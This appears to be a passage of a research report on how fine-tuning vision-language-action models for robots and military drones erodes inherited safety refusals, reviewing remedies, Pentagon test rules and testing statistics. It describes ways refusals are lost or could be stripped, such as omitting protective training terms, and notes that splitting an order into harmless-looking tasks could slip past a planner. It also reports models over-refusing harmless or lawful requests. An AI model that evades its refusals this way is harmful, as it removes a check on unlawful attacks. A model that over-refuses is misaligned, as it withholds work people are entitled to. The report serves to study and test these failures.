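SafeHold left the models less compliant than they were before they were trained on harmful data. It is strange that the unprotected models refused 59 percent of harmless requests while answering nearly all the harmful ones, and that training on harmful answers made the protected models better at programming than the originals. The fall in harmful answers is too large and too consistent across models to dismiss, but the side effects need further checking.

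The scoring also counts an unusable answer as a failed attack, so a broken model can look safe, just as a robot arm that keeps missing can seem to refuse. After LiSA, one model produced "I'm sorry, but I can assist with that that that that" and solved none of 164 programming problems.

When the formula kept only the anchor on the first token, the models still answered 71.9 percent of harmful requests. Adding the first token of the refusal lowered this to 61.7 percent, and adding the rest of the refusal lowered it to 23.1 percent, so protecting only the opening words is not enough. The result is also sensitive to the weight on L_path. For one model, the rate was 34.8 percent at the standard weight, 69.7 percent at half that weight and 59.2 percent at double.

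Nobody has reported trying SafeHold on a robot. It would need few changes to suit a planner that writes text, such as Fury's. In a VLA whose software accepts only movement, a protected sentence would have no effect. The builder would have to replace the eight typed requests with instructions and camera images, and the written refusal with a movement that stops the robot. That seems feasible, but the results from text can't show how well it would work.

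The method also assumes that whoever runs the training wants to keep the refusals. A robot company that downloads an open model runs its own training and can leave out the two extra terms.

### Merging the robot model with its original

If robot training has already done its damage, a builder can try to undo part of it by combining the weights of the VLA with those of the VLM it came from. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, did this without retraining either model. For each weight matrix that the two models share, they computed the difference

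Δ = W_VLA − W_VLM

and wrote it as a sum of simple patterns, ranked from largest to smallest, with a standard technique called singular value decomposition. The merged matrix is

W_merged = W_VLM + Σₖ αₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

where σₖuₖvₖᵀ is the k-th pattern and αₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to keep. If every α is 0, the result is the original VLM's matrix, and if every α is 1, it is the VLA's. The action head has no counterpart in the VLM, so it stays as it is.

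In an invented example, a weight is 0.50 in the VLM and 0.80 in the VLA. Of the 0.30 increase, 0.20 belongs to a pattern that mostly damaged language and 0.10 to a pattern that the robot needs in order to move. Keeping a tenth of the harmful pattern and all of the useful one gives 0.50 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.62. Plain averaging would keep half of each pattern and give 0.65, which might be bad for both language and movement.

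The hard part is choosing the α values, which number about 380,000 for a model with some 3 billion weights. The researchers chose them by gradient descent on a loss with four terms. One rewards good captions, one rewards accurate movements, and two are KL penalties that keep the merged model's outputs close to those of the VLM and the VLA. The table shows the share of questions about pictures that each model answered correctly and its average success on three sets of simulated robot tasks.

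| Model | Questions about pictures | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma (the original VLM) | 53.8% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 91.3% |
| π0.5 merged, one α per layer | 38.2% | 4.3% |
| π0.5 merged, one α per pattern | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 80.0% |
| π0-FAST merged, half and half | 21.7% | 0% |
| π0-FAST merged, one α per pattern | 28.9% | 71.4% |

For π0.5, the method recovered most of the lost language ability with almost no loss of the robot's skill. For π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movement as tokens, it recovered less language ability and reduced the robot's skill more, probably because words and movements share the same output. The robot's skill was also spread over far more patterns than the language loss. Using the 16 largest patterns in each matrix was enough to restore captions, but the robot needed at least 1,024 to succeed in more than 90 percent of trials.

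These experiments tested captioning, answering questions about pictures and manipulation, but not refusals. PaliGemma would have been a poor model for testing refusals because it probably had little safety training to recover. Evidence from text models is also discouraging. Tian and colleagues compared SafeHold with other methods, including SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safety-trained one. The merged models still answered 82.8 percent of harmful coding requests, down from 95.1 percent. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and SafeMERGE's merging rule is cruder than the one used for π0.5, but the result shows that merging doesn't automatically restore refusals.

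A better test would start from a VLM that does refuse, such as one of the Qwen models, and add a term for refusals to the loss that sets the α values. Even if the merged model then refused in words, its action head would still come unchanged from the VLA, so the robot might move anyway.

### Training a robot to stay still

*ROBOSHACKLES* addresses movement directly, with a dataset in which the right response to danger is a "no-op", a command to do nothing. Recording robots injuring people would be unethical, so the researchers created the dangerous scenes artificially from a public collection of real robot-arm recordings. One model described each recording, and another edited its first frame, for example by replacing a mug with a knife and putting a human hand where the mug was going. A video generator then produced the accident. People reviewed the clips and discarded implausible ones.

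The training set has 6,000 of these clips and 6,000 ordinary recordings. The test set has another 1,200 dangerous clips, with instructions in Chinese, Japanese, English and Swahili. They cover injuries to the hands or whole body, fire, electricity, water and falling objects.

The researchers tested thirteen robot policies (models that turn observations into movement) and then retrained one of them, World Guidance or WoG. It predicts a compressed version of what the camera will see next and uses that prediction to choose its movement. For an ordinary clip, the training target remained the recorded movement A. For a dangerous one, it became a string of zeros:

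target = A if the clip is safe, 0 if it is dangerous

A second term in the loss pushed the model's internal prediction away from the dangerous future shown in the generated video.

The researchers had to stop the software that prepares the recordings from turning a zero for the gripper, meant as "do nothing", into a command to open it. Otherwise, a robot that refused might have dropped whatever it was holding. On a drone, a similar mistake could release the payload.

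WoG produced unsafe actions on 98.92 percent of the test clips before retraining and 9.67 percent afterwards. The retrained model did best when a hand was in danger (0.5 percent) and worst with falling objects (18.0 percent). The three evaluation runs gave identical decisions, but they all used the same retrained model, so they don't show whether repeating the retraining would work as well.

These percentages measure stillness more than safety. The test checks the movement the model outputs for a single image, without running it. For WoG, the movement has 16 steps, and it counts as safe only if all six position and rotation values stay below 0.01 at every step. By this standard, an arm that pulls a knife away from someone's hand is unsafe, and so is one that trembles. That helps explain why most of the other policies scored 100 percent. The test would also miss a robot that stays still for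 the first image but starts moving at the next.

Another problem is that all the dangerous training clips came from generators and all the safe ones from real cameras, so WoG might have learned to stop when an image looks edited. It would still do well on the test, because the test images are edited too. To rule this out, researchers could edit harmless objects into the same scenes, such as a spoon beside the hand, and check that the robot still moves. The margin in the second loss term was also chosen by comparing results on the test clips, which probably makes the final figure a little too favourable.

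WoG kept most of its useful skills. In harmless tasks on two simulated robots, average success fell from 73.7 to 64.1 percent in one set of tests, from 54.9 to 52.7 in another and from 46.9 to 43.8 in a third. The paper's supplement gives slightly different figures, and reports that success in the third set rose to 49.0 percent. Success on some individual tasks changed more than the averages. WoG picked up a drinks can in 74.7 percent of trials, down from 92.7, but became better at opening and closing drawers. None of these tasks resembled the dangerous scenes, so they can't show whether the robot now freezes whenever a person comes near.

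### Learning to avoid harm by trial and error

Staying still is a crude form of safety, and a robot that works among people also has to move without hurting them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries a task many times and training favours whatever earned a high score. They gave it a task reward and, separately, a cost for harm, and solved

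maximise J_r(θ), subject to J_c(θ) ≤ b

where J_r is the average reward, J_c the average cost over a run and b the cost the builder will tolerate. In practice, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

−J_r(θ) + λ (J_c(θ) − b)

while adjusting the penalty λ as it goes. If the robot averages 12 collisions a run against a budget of 2, λ rises and each collision becomes more expensive. Once the average is below 2, λ falls again and the robot can concentrate on its task. A fixed penalty would need a lucky guess about how much a collision should count.

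The experiments took place in simulated houses, where the robot had to find objects, pick them up or do both. Its safety cost rose whenever it knocked an unrelated object out of place or hit something that could damage its hardware. The safety cost was 83.58 percent lower on average than with a method that trained only for the task, and task success was slightly higher. The table shows how the budget affected the search for objects.

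| Training | Objects found | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 82.2% | 12.36 |
| Budget of 50% of that cost | 86.8% | 5.91 |
| Budget of 20% | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| Budget of 10% | 82.2% | 1.16 |

Safety training barely reduced task success until the limit on unsafe behaviour became very strict. The safety behaviour also held up fairly well in unfamiliar surroundings. When the researchers changed the houses' colours, lighting and materials all at once, task success fell from 86.5 to 81.7 percent and the score for unsafe behaviour rose from 1.85 to 3.21.

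But SafeVLA doesn't teach a robot to refuse harmful instructions. Every instruction in the experiments was legitimate, and the robot earned its reward by carrying it out. Examples on the *SafeVLA* project page show harm through carelessness, such as a robot that knocks a mailbox off a rack and drags it along. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about a rescue robot that injures the people it is saving. A robot trained this way might avoid bumping into furniture but still obey an instruction to carry a knife to a baby.

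A limit on the average is also weak protection against rare disasters. A budget of 2 allows two small collisions in every run, but also 100 collisions in one run out of 50. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, therefore trained a second network to judge whether the robot can still avoid harm from where it is. The quantity that this network estimates is

V(s) = max over policies of min over time of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ)

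where ℓ is positive in a safe situation and negative in an unsafe one, and γ discounts the distant future. V therefore describes the worst moment on the best course still open to the robot. While the estimate is comfortably positive, training considers only the task. Otherwise, it considers only getting back to safety. Across five environments, the method cut the safety cost by 57 percent compared with SafeVLA and raised task success by 13 percentage points. A VLM supplied the safety scores by answering questions such as how close the nearest obstacle was, so the robot could also learn that model's mistakes.

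Low costs can mislead in this kind of test too. A low cost may only mean that a run ended before the robot reached its goal, as *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) points out in its evaluation of SafeVLA's models. The paper therefore reports cost alongside task success and run length.

### Limits and written rules while the robot runs

Some remedies leave the trained model unchanged and restrict its actions. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can make unsafe movement less likely but sets no firm limit on it, and adds a layer that enforces constraints as the robot moves. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the constraints earlier, while the action head is still turning random numbers into a movement, so that the remaining steps can adapt to each correction. In cluttered simulated scenes, plain π0.5 avoided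 collisions in 18.69 percent of runs. With the constraints, it avoided them in 82.81 percent and completed 81.62 percent of its tasks. AEGIS, which corrects the finished movement, avoided nearly as many collisions but completed only 68.13 percent of the tasks.

These layers can keep an arm away from a vase, but they can't detect an unacceptable order, because a geometric constraint doesn't encode why the robot is moving.

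Google DeepMind has developed robot constitutions, which are rules in ordinary language about what a robot should and shouldn't do. A reasoning model reads the rules, the robot's instruction and a description or image of the scene, then decides whether the task may go ahead. Developers can also train a model on such rules, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution, but rules that stay in the model's instructions are easier to inspect and change. Retraining the VLA underneath doesn't affect these rules, but retraining the reasoning model might make it worse at applying them.

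A separate reasoning model has the same basic weakness as the judge in HazardArena, which missed every case where the harm depended on a fact that wasn't in the picture. A good score for written answers may also be a poor guide to what the same model does when its output steers a machine. On the second version of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests how models deal with physical danger around robots, VLMs refused far less often when they had to mark a location than when they answered in words.

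The builder can use ordinary code to prevent the robot from writing an objection and then carrying on regardless, though the robot can still make the wrong decision. The reasoning model has to output "allow" or "stop" in a fixed format, and the software passes movement commands to the motors only after an "allow". The software treats a missing, late or unreadable answer as a "stop".

### Which remedies fit a weapon

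A rule against ever harming people would not suit an army's strike drone. International humanitarian law allows attacks on enemy fighters and military objects. It forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks on lawful targets when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A useful rule for a weapon therefore depends on who or what the target is, whether someone with authority approved the attack, and the likely harm to civilians.

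Merging looks like a poor fit because it moves a model back toward the original, whose refusals may be the wrong ones. For example, a merge that fully restored the original behaviour of gpt-oss-20b would bring back its refusals of the veterans' legitimate questions.

SafeHold is more adaptable because the builder chooses which requests to protect. Eight general requests about violence could recreate the same problem, but eight clearly unlawful orders in mission format might not, if the rest of the data contained plenty of lawful orders with good plans. The builder would have to measure refusals of both lawful and unlawful orders afterwards.

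Training on dangerous scenes, as in *ROBOSHACKLES*, is limited by information missing from the data. If 100 trucks in the training data look the same and come with the same instruction, but 70 of them are lawful targets and 30 are not, the model receives identical inputs with different correct answers. The best it can do is learn to attack about 70 percent of the time. More footage won't help, because the data would have to include what the camera can't show, such as the evidence for the truck's identity, how old that evidence is, who approved the strike and how many civilians are likely to be nearby.

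A flying drone would also have to refuse with a manoeuvre instead of a no-op, perhaps by turning toward a holding area and messaging the operator. Builders would need demonstrations of this from many points in an attack. A munition seconds from impact may have no safe manoeuvre left.

Cost limits like SafeVLA's would be useful for some purposes, such as teaching a vehicle not to hit its own side's soldiers. But they limit an average, which is the wrong measure for civilian harm because the law judges each attack separately. A budget of 0.1 civilian deaths per strike would permit 99 strikes that kill nobody and one that kills ten people. The worst-case estimate in *ShieldVLA* comes closer to what the law requires, but someone would still have to decide what counts as unsafe when the mission is to destroy something. The method might work for fixed places like hospital grounds, though a boundary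 in ordinary code would do the same job without training.

Written rules probably fit best. Military lawyers can read and amend them, and an officer can supply the authorisation and the civilian estimate with each order. The rules can also require the system to ask when information is missing, which is often better than attacking or refusing. How well they work depends on the facts that reach the reasoning model. A small drone that has lost its radio link may be unable to run a large model or ask its commander a question.

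Every remedy that involves training needs suitable examples, which the datasets described so far don't provide. The labels in *ROBOSHACKLES* cover household injuries, those in the SafeVLA benchmark cover collisions and disturbed objects, and those for the Ukrainian footage cover vehicles and activity. A dataset for weapons would need many pairs of examples labelled by lawyers, like the pairs for testing written orders, with differences in authorisation and expected civilian harm as well as target status. Armed forces may secretly hold a similar dataset. If so, they could train on part of it but would need to keep the rest for testing.

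## What military testing checks after the weights change

A builder that tries any of these remedies still has to show a military customer how the finished robot behaves. The laboratory that released the original model has usually published safety tests, but it ran them before fine-tuning changed the weights. US rules mainly require the armed forces to check that the finished weapon works, that people can control it and that it attacks only what its commander intended. A robot could pass all of these checks even if fine-tuning had removed all of the original model's refusals.

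### What a laboratory's safety report covers

A laboratory's report on a new model gives scores, such as the share of harmful requests that the model declined. Each score holds for one combination of weights, test conditions and output, so it is a value of

S(θ, c, o)

where θ stands for the weights, c for the conditions (inputs, standing instructions, tools and filters) and o for the form of output that the testers scored. The robot's behaviour depends on S(θ′, c′, o′), and a contractor may have changed all three.

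| | In the laboratory's report | In the adapted robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The released version | Fine-tuned, and often compressed to fit on the vehicle |
| Inputs | Mostly typed requests, sometimes with pictures | Mission orders, camera images and telemetry |
| Standing instructions | The laboratory's own, or none | The contractor's, with a new name and role for the model |
| Filters | Sometimes the provider's screening software | None, unless the contractor adds them |
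| Output | Text, which a judge reads for refusals | Commands or movements |

Any one of these changes can lower a score. For example, requiring Qwen3-VL-8B to answer with a location instead of words was enough to remove most of its refusals. Text scores can also miss misalignment that appears only with images. The action head did not exist when the laboratory ran its tests, so no score in the report applies to it.

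A low refusal score in the report on the original model is more useful for predicting the robot's behavior than a high one. If the model rarely refused harmful requests before a contractor adapted it, the robot probably won't refuse them either, unless somebody trained it to, but if the model refused nearly all of them, the robot could have almost any refusal rate. Military testers can still use the report as a baseline if they can get the same requests and scoring method.

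The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) says that technical measures of one module in a military AI system may not correlate directly with how the whole system performs in operations.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. With some exceptions, mostly for defensive systems, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and three before fielding. They verify that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, and that the weapon will break off or ask an operator if it can't complete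 an attack as intended.

Many systems built on foundation models may not need this review. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets. If the commander's order in Scout AI's February demonstration identified the truck, Fury was probably semi-autonomous. An order to destroy any truck in the area wouldn't meet the definition, because the directive doesn't treat a general class of targets as a specific group. Semi-autonomous weapons still have to go through realistic testing. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it would apply to a self-driving infantry vehicle only once it was armed.

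The directive does not require checks of refusals or values that a model inherited from earlier training. It is mainly concerned with "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. If a commander deliberately orders a drone to attack an ambulance and the drone obeys, the attack is a war crime, but it isn't an unintended engagement on an ordinary reading of that definition, because the commander intended to hit the ambulance.

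The directive deliberately places the duty to follow the law of war on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. Anyone who wants the machine to be a second check on those people has to add that requirement separately.

Changes to an approved weapon can trigger a new senior review, but only if they take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive lists changes to algorithms, missions, environments, targets and enemy countermeasures, but doesn't mention weights. Retraining seems to count as a change to the algorithm, because a neural network's weights determine nearly everything it does. But an engineer could argue that the algorithm is unchanged because the code is identical, and the text doesn't settle the matter.

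A separate rule requires testing after later changes to make sure they haven't degraded "critical safety features", a term the directive doesn't define. An emergency stop would surely qualify, but testers might not think to include a refusal that the weapon's designers never asked for.

A bigger problem is that the rule on later changes applies after the weapon's initial operational test, but a contractor normally fine-tunes the model long before that. If the model refused 90 percent of unlawful orders when the contractor downloaded it and 5 percent at the first operational test, then 5 percent is the baseline, and a later update that leaves it at 5 percent passes. Regression testing can detect whether an update reduces the refusals that remain, but not whether the original fine-tuning had already removed others.

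The superseded version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had the same starting point. It required a "regression test of the software", while the 2023 text calls for the best means and methods available to the department. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 clause excluded the legal review from this waiver, and the 2023 clause does not, although another paragraph still requires military departments to carry out legal reviews.

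Outsiders know little about how the senior review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has shared little about which weapons the directive has affected.

### A test manual that leaves out generative AI

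The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing, in which military testers try a system under realistic conditions. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems and focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test methods for them mature.

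A narrow target detector like those in Ukraine fits this description well, but a planner like Fury's falls outside it because it writes text and is therefore generative AI. A VLA is harder to place. Its builders train it on demonstrations, a form of supervised learning, but its backbone is a generative model and a flow-matching head generates its movements from random numbers. So the manual most clearly covers the battlefield models that never had refusals, and excludes those most likely to have inherited some. The exclusion doesn't exempt a weapon from Directive 3000.09, but it leaves testers without the manual's detailed procedures.

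Several military test procedures would suit a fine-tuned foundation model. The test plan has to state when and how often developers train the model, and which regression tests each training run requires. It also has to allow for two training runs on the same data producing different models. Cao and colleagues found that refusals sometimes varied widely between runs that differed only in the random seed. Testers also have to consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit different hardware, which few people would think of as retraining.

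The manual also requires a set of test data that the developers never see. This set has to include cases unlike the training data, so that a model can't pass by memorising its training examples. Testers are supposed to work with the program manager on contracts that give them access to the developer's training data and trained models. The program manager also has to set criteria for when a fielded system needs retesting.

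Some of the manual's measures relate to inherited behaviour but don't test it directly. Testers have to record how often a system performs unintended tasks, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. A drone that refused a lawful attack would do badly on these measures, but one that no longer refused anything might do very well, since it would carry out every order as its users expected. The manual also covers system safety and the Pentagon's principles for ethical AI, but contains no test of whether a model declines unlawful orders.

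### Advice for developmental testers

Developmental testing comes before operational testing, while engineers are still building the system. The main text on it is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the department's manuals set out what it requires and its guidebooks explain how to do it. The guidebook is therefore advice to contractors rather than a requirement.

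The guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". It points out that people often use such models for tasks they weren't trained to do, so testers may have to find out which other tasks a model does reliably, as well as how well it does the intended one. The guidebook's example is ChatGPT's ability to write programs, which surprised its developers, but such testing could extend to inherited refusals.

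The guidebook's most useful advice here is about the difference between average and worst-case behaviour. Engineers who test an aircraft at two altitudes can usually estimate its performance in between, and they know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. They have no comparable theory for machine-learning models. Small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output, and failures may be scattered between the tested points. According to the guidebook, standard statistical designs therefore tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are.

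A planner that declines orders to attack a hospital or an ambulance might still obey an order to attack a field clinic, because one change of wording may be enough to make it comply. The guidebook recommends adversarial testing, in which software searches for failures and uses each result to choose the next test. It also advises that regression tests of systems that keep learning cover worst-case as well as average performance.

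Like the directive, the guidebook focuses mostly on mission performance and human control. It recommends testing whether undesired behaviour can be detected and the system switched off. These safeguards are important when a drone malfunctions, but they depend on a person who wants to stop it, and in the ambulance example the person who could switch the system off was the one who gave the order.

A newer companion, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that act with little or no operator involvement. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports on an addition to the Pentagon's formal rules, a manual about testing systems against cyberattack, which is a separate problem from what fine-tuning does to a model.

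### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the rules described above are those of 2023.

The memorandum makes it official policy to adapt commercial and open-source AI, so the Pentagon can expect to retrain many more general-purpose models. It also sets a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing AI in national security, and calls for a test range if money is available.

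The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerability is the property most closely related to inherited values, because the memorandum defines it as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". A steerability test would show whether the government can change a model's objectives, but not necessarily which objectives the model pursues without steering or what caution it lost during fine-tuning. A model that adopted any objective it was given might even score best.

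The memorandum could still lead testers to look for inherited refusals in order to remove them. It forbids any arrangement that lets a company prevent the use of an AI system that soldiers depend on, and an official might see a trained refusal as such an arrangement. Unless testers measured refusals of lawful and unlawful orders separately, they might remove both.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) describes a Senate Armed Services Committee draft that would codify the senior review, set criteria for testing, and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate provisions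 would also require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Those details could reveal a loss of refusals, but only if someone had tested for it.

Another proposal, from CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, is that the Pentagon should treat the chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system in its own right. This would help with systems like Fury, where the planner runs separately from the drones. A review focused on the drones could overlook the planner, the only model in the system that was ever trained to refuse.

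### British rules and legal reviews of new weapons

Britain's counterpart is Joint Service Publication 936, the defence ministry's rules on dependable AI. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, the November 2024 version uses the standard "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British framework uses "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment".

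The choice between human "oversight", "control" and "judgement" has little bearing on refusals, because all three standards concern what people can do to the machine. An officer could meet any of them while supervising either a drone that refuses unlawful orders or one that never refuses anything.

Britain is also bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews.

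Article 36 doesn't specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons covers existing weapons whose function has changed and weapons modified after passing a review. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive explicitly lists modification alongside acquisition and procurement. None of these texts specifies how much a network's weights have to change before lawyers must review the weapon again.

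Whether a retrained model needs a new legal review should depend on what the lawyers relied on in the first one. If a human picks every target and the model only flies the drone, a retrained model that flies equally well gives them little reason to repeat the review. If the drone has to distinguish soldiers from civilians by itself, the weapon's legality depends on how well the model does it, and every retraining changes what the lawyers approved. The same applies if a state cites the model's refusals as one of its safeguards against unlawful attacks.

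The loss of refusals alone would seldom make a weapon unlawful. In an Article 36 review, reviewers ask whether forces can use a weapon lawfully. Rifles are legal, for example, even though a soldier can fire one at an ambulance. A drone whose model no longer refuses any order may likewise pass the review, because a careful commander could use it lawfully.

### What a clean test can establish

Even a test aimed directly at refusals can prove less than it seems to. Suppose testers give a planner n unlawful orders and it declines all of them. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is the p that makes that chance 5 percent:

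(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 100 trials would raise the limit from 3 to about 4.7 percent.

The trials also have to be independent. Testers could reach 3,000 by running 30 orders 100 times each, but if the model gives the same answer to the same order every time, they have learned only 30 things and the limit is 9.5 percent. Repeated runs usually fall somewhere in between. A standard correction is

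n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per order and ρ measures how similar those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 275, and the limit is 1.1 percent.

Realistic missions include too few unlawful orders to test reliably whether a planner will decline them. If one order in 1,000 is unlawful, a realistic test of 3,000 orders will contain about three unlawful ones. A planner that declined all three could still fail on as many as 63 percent of such orders. Directive 3000.09 rightly calls for realistic testing, but testers also need to write unlawful orders deliberately to measure how the planner handles them.

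The limit also applies only to orders like those in the test. It describes an average over them, so a particular wording could still fail every time. The guidebook's adversarial searches are therefore a useful addition to random trials.

Retraining weakens all of this evidence, because the clean trials describe the old weights. Suppose the old model passed 3,000 trials and the retrained one has passed 100. If testers count each old trial as worth a fraction w of a new one, the limit becomes roughly

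3 / (100 + 3,000w)

The limit is just under 0.1 percent with w = 1, which assumes that retraining changed nothing relevant. It rises to 0.75 percent with w = 0.1 and 3 percent with w = 0. Choosing w requires evidence of how much the behaviour has changed, and the chat experiments give little reason for a high value. A cautious tester would start with w = 0 and use the old results to decide which orders to try first.

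A short retest can also miss a real deterioration. If retraining raises the failure rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, a run of 100 trials will still show no failures 37 percent of the time. A contractor that ran this test after each weekly update could easily approve a worse model, even if it acted carefully and in good faith.

### Faster buying and a smaller test office

Retraining makes repeated tests more necessary, but the Pentagon is trying to buy faster and has cut back its main independent tester. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees operational tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not to the people who buy or build the weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number, saying the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The Pentagon's budget request a year later proposed cutting the office's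 funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. The Senate committee's draft would still make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts.

In September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new military command for drones and robots. He promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" there, with soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs adapting equipment in rapid cycles (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command.

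*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists no milestones for testing. The memorandum, dated 30 November, set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operations. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. It needs legislation to create the command, but according to the memorandum, the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

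The department has also been speeding up its purchases of counter-drone weapons. In October a spokesperson for its counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The guidance that followed aims to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

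The case for speed is serious. Ukrainian engineers retrain their models when Russian forces change their camouflage, and a detector that spent six months in testing might be useless by the time it arrives. Soldiers without a working defence against drones die during the delay. Use at the front also produces better evidence than any test range can, because a real enemy is trying to defeat the system. The White House adds that rivals are deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and that better AI can reduce harm to civilians.

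Frontline use is a poor way to learn what a model will refuse. Soldiers quickly notice if a drone misses tanks, but they rarely find out whether it would attack an ambulance, because hardly anybody gives that order. When somebody does, the victims can't report the drone's failure to refuse, and the unit that gave the order has a strong reason not to.

An independent tester also has less reason than a builder or a user to stop testing once the results are good enough. In a letter to Hegseth about the planned revision of the directive, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty change could endanger American servicemembers and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if it compressed testing or limited the human judgement of commanders and operators.

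The conflict between speed and testing may be smaller for refusals than either side suggests. A text planner that takes ten seconds to answer can work through 3,000 orders in a little over eight hours, or less if several copies share the work. Simulated flights take longer. At six minutes each, 3,000 flights take 300 hours on one machine or three hours on 100. Writing the orders and having military lawyers label them takes the most time, but the Pentagon would need to do most of that only once. It could then repeat the test after every update, though testers would have to keep adding new orders because contractors could train their models on the old ones.

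### A before-and-after test

Such a test should compare three models from the same line: the safety-trained original as the contractor received it, the military-tuned version trained on orders and plans, and the robot version that outputs movement. Each would get the same matched pairs of lawful and unlawful orders. The main measurements are again the share of lawful orders refused (r_L), the share of unlawful orders refused (r_U) and the difference between them (d).

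Testers should give the original model the test twice, with answers once in words and once in the command format the vehicles use. Otherwise, a difference caused by the output format would look like an effect of fine-tuning.

| Model | Output | Lawful orders refused (r_L) | Unlawful orders refused (r_U) | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Words | 60% | 95% | 35 |
| Original | Commands | 15% | 50% | 35 |
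| Military-tuned | Commands | 2% | 45% | 43 |
| Robot | Movement | 2% | 6% | 4 |

Refusals of unlawful orders fell by 89 points from the top row to the bottom. The switch to commands accounts for 45 of those points, before any retraining. Military tuning accounts for only 5, and it made the model more useful to an army by removing most of its refusals of lawful orders. The step to movement accounts for the remaining 39. Comparing only the top and bottom rows hides this breakdown and might lead someone to blame the military data. The builder should look for a remedy in the step to movement, perhaps by adding demonstrations of turning back.

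With 200 pairs, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the 5-point drop could be chance. Giving every model the same orders helps, because testers can count the orders that the original refused and a tuned model obeyed. They should also repeat the military tuning with at least three random seeds. If possible, they should train another copy of the original on the same amount of harmless data, to separate the effect of military content from that of fine-tuning in general.

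For the robot version, testers would count a run as compliance once the drone passed the point of commitment. In a system like Fury, where a planner directs smaller models, they would test each model separately and then the whole chain. An order that the planner would refuse in one sentence might get through if it were split into six harmless-looking tasks.

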